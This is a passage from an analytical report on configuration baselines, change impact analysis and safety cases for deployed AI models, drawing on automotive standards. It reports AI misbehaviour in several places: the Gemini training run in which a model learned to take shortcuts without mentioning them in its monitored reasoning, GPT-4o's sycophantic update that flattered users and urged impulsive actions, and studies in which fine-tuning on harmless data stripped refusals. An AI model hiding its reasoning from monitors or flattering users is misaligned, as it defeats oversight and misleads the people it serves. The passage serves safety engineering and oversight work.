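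| Filters | Input filter 5; output filter 9, threshold 0.7 | Blocking all mentions of overdoses |
| Tools | Drug interaction lookup 2, read-only | Permission to edit patient records |
| Retrieval sources | Clinical guidelines as of 30 November 2026 | A revised dosing guideline |
| Stored memory | Off | Letting the model recall earlier patients |

The baseline would also list the test report and safety case revision that describe this combination. If the company tries a new prompt on 5% of users, it is running two baselines, and the log for each answer should record which baseline produced it.

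The company can freeze a copy of the clinical guidelines, but not the web. If the model searched live pages, the company could only record the search tool's version and save the pages behind each answer. Memory is also hard to freeze, because its contents differ for every user and change with every conversation.

A company that rents its model has a larger gap in its records. It can record its own prompt, tools and documents, but it may have only a product name to enter in the rows for weights, training data, tokenizer and serving. It would need the supplier to keep those records and disclose at least their hashes.

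Car engineers have not fully worked out what to record for neural networks either. Radlak and colleagues map the frozen weights, training settings and datasets to software unit design, and the training frameworks to the development environment. Their table covers change management and software tools from Part 8 but has no row for configuration management, so no document in the mapping links a set of weights to the dataset and tools used to produce it. They include back-to-back tests that compare the trained network with the version that runs in the car. Such tests would also be useful for language models, because developers often compress the weights or compile them for different chips before release.

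### Three failures in company accounts

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. According to xAI's public statement, someone had modified the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

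A controlled baseline would have caught this quickly, provided it included the prompt and not just the weights. A program could compare the running prompt's hash with the approved prompt's hash every minute, raise an alarm at the first mismatch and restore the approved text. The mismatch is a case of configuration drift, which RoboticLab's *Configuration Concepts and Challenges* describes as a system's actual state deviating from its documented configuration. That source lists manual changes that bypass automation as one cause and periodic audits as one remedy. The alarm would fail if the person who edited the prompt could also edit the baseline, so the two need separate permissions.

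Anthropic's models had a less visible problem that summer. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), traces weeks of degraded answers to three faults in how it served Claude:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A load-balancing change on 29 August made this worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.
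- On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- On the same day, new code for selecting the next token triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for those chips. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token.

A baseline would have helped with some of these faults more than others. If the log for each answer had named the server configuration, the routing error would have shown up as a mismatch with the intended one. An audit would have found the misconfiguration if the servers differed from the approved settings, but not if someone had approved the wrong settings. No comparison would have caught the compiler bug, because Anthropic was running the code and compiler it meant to run. Only testing the output could expose that bug, and the company's usual evaluations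 missed what users were noticing.

In that case, the baseline would have been more useful for diagnosis, because engineers could have looked up every model that used the new code and compiler. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Claude Opus 3 to its list of affected models on 12 September, 18 days after it deployed the code. Two of the faults began on the same day and produced overlapping symptoms, so a dated list of changes for each type of server would also have made them easier to separate.

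*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that loses reward for mentioning a shortcut can learn to take it without mentioning it.

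Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence.

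This was a small run that did not feed into any production model, so a record limited to released weights would have omitted it. The relevant configuration item is the grader settings, which define what each grader can see. If the approved settings hid the reasoning from graders, automatically comparing the run's settings with them could have stopped the run before it started. If the approved settings already contained the mistake, the comparison would have found no mismatch, and a reviewer would have had to notice the mistake by reading them. Even then, the settings are worth keeping because the developer can search them for other runs with the same mistake and check whether any released model descends from one.

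### Why a model may not reproduce exactly

Repeating a training run seldom produces the same weights, whereas recompiling the same source code with the same tools usually produces the same program. Developers can record the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, but rounding errors can still differ between runs.

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 and 4 first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A chip splits these sums among thousands of processors, and the order can depend on which one finishes first, how many chips are used and which software library is installed.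 Each training step builds on the weights from the last one, so tiny differences can grow. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from answers it writes itself, so one different word can change the rest of the run.

The data may also no longer exist, because a developer may have to delete records at a user's request or after a copyright dispute. Keeping them only to reproduce an old model could be unlawful.

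Developers have to store the weights themselves, because the training record can be used to trace where they came from but is a poor means of recreating them. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights are of limited use without the tokenizer and serving software, and the chips the model ran on may eventually disappear from data centres.

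Keeping old versions in working order allows them to be tested with benchmarks created after their release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist.

The same weights can give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models normally choose among likely tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, but its answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. If two tokens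 are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

He and colleagues asked a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the standard software took 26 seconds and an improved version of their software took 42.

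A developer could use the slower mode for safety tests and investigations and the faster one for customers, but then it would be testing a different serving configuration from the one in use. It could instead accept some variation and measure it. In the lane-keeping example, Radlak and colleagues propose testing ten independently trained networks (the number is again arbitrary) to see whether training gives consistent results.

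### Tools for identifying a model

Many developers already sell dated versions of their models so that customers can keep using one release after a newer one appears. But the date identifies a release only if the company keeps its promise to serve that release under it. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for the 25 March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a version dated 6 May. Replying in *Massive Regression*, a thread on its developer forum, Google acknowledged that developers needed more warning and promised early notice of future switches and guidelines on stability. A dated name also usually covers only the model, so Claude Sonnet 4 kept its name and date throughout the serving faults.

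Cryptographic signing gives stronger evidence for models that people can download. The developer hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files came from that developer and that nobody has altered them since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. Customers of a hosted model cannot make this check because they never receive the files. A signature also does not show that a model is safe or that its developer described the training honestly.

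An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as datasets, parent models and software libraries. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for AI. If a developer discovers that someone tampered with a dataset, they can search these lists for every model that used the dataset. The list is only a declaration, though, and outsiders can't confirm that the list is complete by inspecting the model's weights.

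Some companies also publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI started posting Grok's on GitHub after the May 2025 incident. Readers can compare versions and question new instructions, but they have to trust that the published text is the one in use. The prompts that business customers write for their own products normally stay private.

Audrey Tang argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that this dependence on trust undermines published safety cases. A developer may let outside auditors test a model and may use open-source testing tools, but no outsider can confirm that the auditors tested the system the public now uses, or that the transcript of the tests is complete. A product called "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where reproducible builds let people check each component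 against a hash. The contrast holds for much of Debian Linux, which outsiders can rebuild from source, but not for proprietary systems such as Windows.

Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of each deployed version, and makes its answers repeatable with software like that of He and colleagues.
2. The developer runs its published safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which program it ran. The record contains complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
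3. The developer places a copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a date or condition for its release, such as the point when public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcripts.

Before the release date, a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that a particular model produced particular answers, without revealing the model's weights. These proofs still take far more computation than running the model, so for large models they could cover only a sample of answers.

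How well the proposal identifies the system the auditors tested depends on what the hash covers. A hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same during both the Grok and the Claude incidents. The hash would also have to cover at least the system prompt, filters, sampling settings and serving software, and the developer would need to publish a new one whenever any of them changed. Because a developer could publish one hash and run another system, customers would also need certified evidence from the servers that answer their requests. Tang's second step supplies such evidence for the safety tests, but extending it to everyday use would take much more work.

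## Which changes to a model should reopen its safety case

Under ISO 26262, engineers analyse each proposed change to decide how much evidence to redo. A new hash shows that an AI model or the software around it has changed, but not whether the change matters for safety. A developer that redid its whole safety case for every edited sentence in a system prompt could hardly release anything. Redoing it only for new flagship models would miss smaller updates such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which went so badly that the company withdrew it within days.

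### How engineers process a change

Eclipse S-CORE's *Guideline* turns the standard's change management clause (Part 8, clause 8) into a working procedure for car software:

1. A contributor files a change request with a unique number, the reason, an exact description and the release it is meant for.
2. The contributor adds an impact analysis, which covers safety, security, effort and the necessary checks, and lists every work product that the change affects.
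3. The project lead and an architect, with help from the safety manager, check the request and accept or reject it.
4. A team implements the change and links every related task to the request.
5. The team confirms that the change works and that the test results and reports exist.
6. The team closes the request, which stays in the tracking system as the record.

Eclipse S-CORE's *Process Requirements* describes an impact analysis tool that follows trace links first to directly connected work products and then to the ones beyond. It follows most links in only one direction. A change to a stakeholder's requirement affects the feature requirements derived from it, but not vice versa. The tool can skip links to tests, because the project expects a test to fail automatically once the code no longer matches it.

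That shortcut is risky for an AI model, because the model can pass every existing test even though its behaviour has changed in ways the tests don't measure. The analysis therefore has to cover whether the tests are still the right ones.

Standards for safety-critical systems generally require impact analysis without explaining how to do it. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues try to provide that guidance for railways and the process industry. They consider trace links and relevant documentation the most important inputs, and expect the analysis to be extremely difficult and costly without them. They also want engineers to assess the risk of not making the change. An AI developer that delays an update to recheck its evidence may be leaving a known jailbreak open while it does so.

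Finished change impact analyses are also evidence for the safety case. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems with more than a million lines of code, some of it derived from 1980s code. Its engineers analyse every source code change before making it, using a template with questions such as whether the problem is safety critical and which library items the change affects. The collected answers are a crucial part of the safety case the company presents to an outside assessor.

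### Tracing a change through the argument

A change can break a safety argument even if the product still works. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) describes a method for finding the break. Kelly and McDermid developed it after discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who had trouble following the knock-on effects of a change through long documents. They therefore work on a GSN diagram of the argument and treat each goal, assumption and piece of evidence in it as a configuration item.

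In what they call the damage phase, an engineer puts a cross on the element that the change challenges. The challenge then spreads according to two rules:

- If the element is a piece of evidence, the challenge moves up to the claim that it supports, then to the claim above that, and possibly to the top goal.
- If the element is an assumption or other context, the challenge affects the claim it is attached to and every claim beneath it, because those claims inherit the context. From each of these, it can move up again.

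In the recovery phase, the engineer chooses a repair and works down from the highest damaged claim until every claim has evidence again. The repair is also a change, so it needs the same analysis.

Kelly and McDermid apply the method to a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest test run took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool. This challenges the tool's results, then the 2.7-second claim that depends on them, and then the 5-second goal. The test runs still support the goal, with a margin of 2.6 seconds. The engineers could accept this weaker argument, but rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably the most effective repair. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would update the 2.7-second claim and leave the 5-second goal unchanged.

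The goal still holds because it has a safety margin and two different kinds of evidence. The second kind protects the claim only if the same fault cannot undermine both, and a GSN diagram does not show every dependency they share. For example, if a developer uses one judge model to grade two benchmarks, a fault in the judge puts both scores in doubt, even though the diagram shows them as separate circles.

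The rules identify what a change might affect, and an engineer has to decide which of those elements are actually affected. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for each "no-impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the full consequences of a change. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) automates part of this work with an algorithm that marks each element of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. However, *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, finds that existing methods flag more elements than a change affects, and that companies still update their safety cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error.

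### Five kinds of change to a model

The method carries over to AI models, but the result depends heavily on what has changed:

| Change | What it challenges first | What the developer has to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every test result for the old weights | All claims about behaviour, and the claims about the training data |
| Fine-tuning | Every test result for the old weights, and the stated use if the new task differs | The new task, and safety behaviour that the new examples never mention |
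| New system prompt | Test results obtained with the old prompt | Behaviour with the complete new prompt |
| Compressing the weights | Test results for the uncompressed weights | Differences between the two versions, especially where the original barely passed |
| New tool | The item definition and hazard analysis | The hazards, then the requirements, then the tests |

The trace links for a trained model end at its data, so nobody can show by reasoning alone that a retrained model still refuses a particular request. The developer has to assume by default that new weights could invalidate any claim about the model's behaviour, and needs a test result to support each "no-impact" decision.

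Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat for every release, so the difficult decision is when to repeat expensive tests, such as having outside experts spend weeks trying to break the safeguards. To decide, the developer should compare the new model with the last one the experts examined, not just with the previous release. If a company tolerates a drop of half a percentage point in a safety score at each update, ten updates could lower the score by five points without any single update exceeding the limit.

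A new tool can require the most work even though the weights stay the same. Suppose the hospital system from the earlier baseline sometimes writes the wrong dose in a summary, and the company uses the ASIL scale to rate this hazard S3 and E4. While the system can only read records, a doctor will nearly always catch the error by checking the original note, so the hazard is rated C1, which gives a sum of 8 and ASIL B. If a new tool lets the model write the dose into the patient's prescription, hardly anyone may notice the error in time, so the rating becomes C3, which gives a sum of 10 and ASIL D. The old test results are still accurate, but they support a requirement that is no longer strict enough.

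A change record can be short if the impact analysis behind it is careful. This one, with invented entries, covers a two-word addition to the hospital system's prompt:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | CR-212, from the product team, against release 3.1 |
| Reason | Doctors complain that the summaries are too long |
| Exact change | Add "Be brief" to system prompt version 18; change nothing else |
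| Claims challenged | Summaries include every allergy and current medicine; summaries state doses correctly |
| Claims unaffected, with reason | Patient data stay on the hospital's servers, because the prompt has no influence on network access |
| Risk of doing nothing | Doctors skip long summaries and miss warnings |
| Decision to proceed | The safety manager approves testing but not release |
| Limits, set before testing | At most 2 missing allergies and no wrong doses in 2,000 notes; no unresolved objection from two doctors who read 100 summaries |
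| First result | 31 missing allergies, so the change fails |
| Revised change | "Be brief, but list every allergy and current medicine" |
| Second result | 1 missing allergy and no wrong doses, but one doctor finds the summaries "too sure of themselves" |
| Follow-up | The team finds that the model now omits words such as "suspected", adds a claim and a test for this, and revises the prompt again |
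| Release decision | The safety manager approves release 3.2 after all tests pass, first for one hospital and two weeks later for the rest |
| New baseline | Release 3.2, prompt version 19, safety case revision 9 |

The doctor's remark matters because it concerns a problem the company had no test for. If the company had relied only on the numerical limits, it would have released the second version.

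### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI received a similar remark before it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

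By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Kelly and McDermid's method would have required a separate impact analysis for the prompt change, though a company making an emergency repair to a model already in service might reasonably do the analysis afterwards.

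OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each one, it usually tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

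The company ran automated evaluations of the combined model on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks".

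Some of these expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

An impact analysis would have given the company a reason to distrust those numbers. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the measures in the A/B test. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter will score better on that test, so a good result was weak evidence that the change had done no harm. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the change challenged the A/B evidence. The expert testers, who objected, were a more independent source of evidence.

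The second gap was that one requirement had no test. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company also had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". A trace table would have shown an empty cell next to that rule, but the company would still have needed someone to build the test.

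The decision is easy to blame in hindsight. Testers may have a vague sense that a model feels off before many harmless updates, and a company that cancelled a launch over every such remark would release very little. But OpenAI could have postponed the launch until somebody had found out what was bothering the testers, as the hospital company does in the invented record.

OpenAI then changed its process, and listed among its lessons that no launch is small. It promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release checks and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. OpenAI had not announced the update because it considered the changes fairly subtle, and the release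 notes had too little information about them. It promised to announce such updates in future, along with their known limitations.

That lesson supports a low threshold for starting an impact analysis. Updates may still need different amounts of testing, and OpenAI did not publish a rule for deciding how much each one needs.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a more detailed account of how it approves new software. Waymo (2025) noted at the time that the industry had no consensus on how to judge whether a system is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo staff, describes a review of each candidate configuration, meaning specific hardware and software on a specific vehicle for a specific use. The twelve criteria include cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, compliance with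 traffic rules and the car's behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.

Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to explain away a poor result once a launch date is close. A separate team of safety experts writes the safety case, partly to reduce confirmation bias.

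The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog from the approved conditions, cap the total distance the fleet may drive, allow less driving in a city where the company is less certain of the system, or start with part of the fleet. During the rollout, Waymo monitors whether the cars perform as predicted. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, likewise recommend a phased rollout for systems with machine learning, because engineers can rarely determine the full impact of a change in advance. They also want the operator to update the safety case after a change and have it approved.

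When Waymo reviews a new configuration, it combines tests of that configuration with road data from earlier ones, where that data is still relevant to how the new one behaves. The company's confidence depends on the mix. For a substantial change to the platform, such as new sensors or a new vehicle model, it may add special reviews. Some changes also go to an outside authority. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an amendment to its deployment on 21 November 2025 and had also approved a new vehicle platform for driverless use.

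The twelve criteria have no fixed order of priority, and Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number, so the final decision is a judgement, as it was at OpenAI. They also publish no targets, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the process is. Still, Waymo has a set procedure for problems that its measurements miss. New metrics enter the review for information only and can later become formal criteria. A single event has also been enough to block an entire deployment.

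An AI developer could copy most of these release controls. It could offer a new model to 1% of users, withhold a new tool from teenagers' accounts, or cap requests in the first week. But a cap on requests limits harm less reliably than a cap on mileage, because one answer to the wrong person could do more damage than a million ordinary conversations.

### Legal and company definitions of a significant change

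Regulators and AI companies have tried to define in advance which changes are large enough to need a new assessment. Their definitions differ mainly in what they compare the change with:

| Rule | What requires a new assessment | Who applies the definition |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | The manufacturer, within limits that the regulator has approved |
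| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider |
| EU code of practice, most advanced models | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for considering the risks acceptable | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer, using criteria it has published |
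| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Anthropic |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed process for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it submits a device for review. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and expects to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan would state which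 data the company will collect, how it will retrain the software and what accuracy the new version must reach. It would allow the company to release the new version without another submission only if that version reached the required accuracy.

This helps with frequent updates, because the regulator reviews the method once instead of every version. But the device must keep its intended use, and the plan must describe specific modifications. A developer could write such a plan for the hospital summariser. For a general-purpose assistant, the developer could plan particular operations, such as compressing the weights or adding a language, but not an open-ended effort to make the model more helpful.

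The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The description therefore has to be specific, because a provider that listed only "improved performance" could exempt almost any change.

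The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to Kelly and McDermid's method. Its safety chapter is voluntary and covers the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, and better test methods that cast doubt on old results. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before release. This rule can cover changes that don't alter the model's weights, but it works only if the original justification was specific enough for someone to notice that it had failed.

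California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the computation used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes the general approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims, and notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Letting companies write the definition suits a fast-moving technology,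 but a company could choose a threshold that its routine updates never reach.

The companies' thresholds mostly concern capability. Anthropic's 2025 rule has the advantage of counting accumulated changes, so a long series of small improvements eventually triggers an assessment. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's February 2026 policy adds a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers changes in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

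Few of these rules would clearly have required a new assessment for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. ChatGPT was not a medical device or, in general use, a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The update changed the model's manner more than its abilities, so it would not have crossed capability thresholds. The EU code's coverage of harmful manipulation might have applied, but only if OpenAI had recognised the sycophancy before release. Rules about catastrophic risk can reasonably exclude sycophancy, but a developer that wants its safety case to cover everyday harm needs a second trigger for changes in behaviour. A new reward signal would be an obvious change to include.

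### When another company fine-tunes the model

Many changes to a model happen outside the company that first trained it. Myklebust and colleagues point out that the first edition of ISO 26262 separated a change, which engineers apply during an item's lifecycle, from a modification, which creates a new item from an existing one. By that definition, OpenAI's update to its own assistant was a change. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model into a hospital summariser has made a new item, which needs its own item definition, hazard analysis and safety case.

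The company will want to reuse the original developer's evidence, and ISO 26262 offers two ways to do so. The first is to treat the model as a safety element out of context, with stated assumptions of use, for example that a doctor reads every summary, that the input is in English, and that a filter removes instructions hidden in patient notes. If nurses act on summaries that no doctor has read, the first assumption is false and the developer's evidence no longer supports the company's claim.

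The second is the development interface agreement, a written agreement between customer and supplier that Part 8 requires. It covers production, operation, service and decommissioning as well as development, and the same requirements apply to subcontractors at every level. The customer must also evaluate whether the supplier can develop comparable products to the required ASIL. The clause does not apply to purchases that place no responsibility for safety on the supplier, so it would not cover a model provider whose standard terms exclude that responsibility. The customer would then have to qualify the model.

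Both arrangements normally leave the element as the supplier made it. A carmaker that buys a radar checks the assumptions and connects the device, but doesn't rewrite its firmware. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and even training on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. ISO allows a project to modify an off-the-shelf element if the element's specification covers the change. According to Synopsys, a company that modifies or reuses an existing element must also analyse whether the element still meets its safety requirements in the new context. A model developer would therefore have to specify how far customers may fine-tune the model before the safety evidence stops applying, and nobody yet knows how to set that limit reliably.

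If the customer fine-tunes through an API, the provider keeps the weights and runs the training on its own servers, so an agreement could work. The two companies might divide the work like this:

| Activity | Provider | Hospital company |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Screens them for harmful content | Records their source and checks their medical accuracy |
| Tests after fine-tuning | Repeats its general safety tests and shares the results | Tests for missing allergies, wrong doses and other hazards of the product |
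| New version of the base model | Gives six months' notice and keeps the old version available | Fine-tunes again and reopens the safety case |
| Serious incident | Preserves the logs and can suspend the model | Informs the hospitals and investigates the clinical cause |

The notice period matters because fine-tuned weights are specific to one base model. When the provider retires that model, the hospital company has to repeat its training on a different one, which puts all the existing evidence about behaviour in doubt at once. Without an agreed notice period, the company might have to do this on a date that suits only the provider.

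When a model's weights are open, the agreement may have no second party. The developer publishes the files under a licence, often without knowing who downloads them, and cannot screen the training examples, repeat its tests or suspend the model. It can still publish its evidence and assumptions, which makes the model a kind of safety element out of context. Once someone fine-tunes the weights, only that person can test the result. The hospital company gains some control, because nobody else can retire or change its copy, and it can run any tests it likes. But it also takes on the general safety tests that an API provider could repeat for it, and a small company may not have the staff to do them well.

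EU law addresses the narrower question of when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold for the computing power used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original model. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document its own training and data but not the original developer's.

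Very few companies that fine-tune a model will come near this threshold. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so for full training of the same model, compute is proportional to the number of tokens. If the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and the hospital company fine-tunes it on 100 million, the company uses 1/150,000 of the original compute. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become the model's provider.

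The threshold is a sensible way to allocate paperwork, because companies can calculate it and it spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they barely changed. But it is a poor guide to safety, because training on a small set of examples can remove a behaviour that took the original developer months to train. The hospital company may still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system or the manufacturer of a medical device, but someone who removes the refusals from an open model and republishes it as a general assistant could stay far below the compute threshold.

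## How much test evidence survives an update

A company that fine-tunes a model on a small dataset cannot tell from the size of the change how many old test results still hold. Repeating every test after every update is expensive, so engineers who maintain conventional software usually repeat only the tests that a change could affect.

### Why regression testing needs separate parts

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work, and regression testing means repeating earlier tests to find such faults. Suppose the AEB software has 900 tests and an engineer changes the function that switches on the warning lamp. The engineer finds 40 tests that run that function or others that use its output. The team repeats those 40 and carries over the results of the other 860.

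The 860 results hold only if the changed function cannot affect the rest of the program in some other way. Programmers work to prevent this by having functions exchange data through declared interfaces, and the hardware can stop one program from writing into another's memory. ISO 26262 calls the absence of such effects freedom from interference, and requires evidence of it when software parts with different ASILs run side by side.

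A neural network has no such boundaries, because training on a few examples adjusts weights that the network also uses for every other input. Training fewer weights does not solve this. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, typically less than 1% of the total, but every answer still passes through the layers that contain these additions. Retraining can also rearrange the network, so Salay and colleagues warn that parts of an earlier safety assessment are hard to reuse.

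Updates may be especially likely to damage refusals. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research suggesting that a small part of the weight space carries much of a model's safety training, and that training on an unrelated task overwrites it. Other researchers dispute this because they could not cleanly separate safety from capability in the weights. Engineers can't use either account to select tests, because ordinary training can damage refusals if the first is right, and refusals are mixed up with everything else the model does if the second is right.

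### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on public datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers. After a single pass through the data, they sent each model a set of harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers:

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
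|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage varied by type of request. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a test on one kind of request could have missed most of the damage. The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that adapts a model for schools without realising that it has also removed the safeguards.

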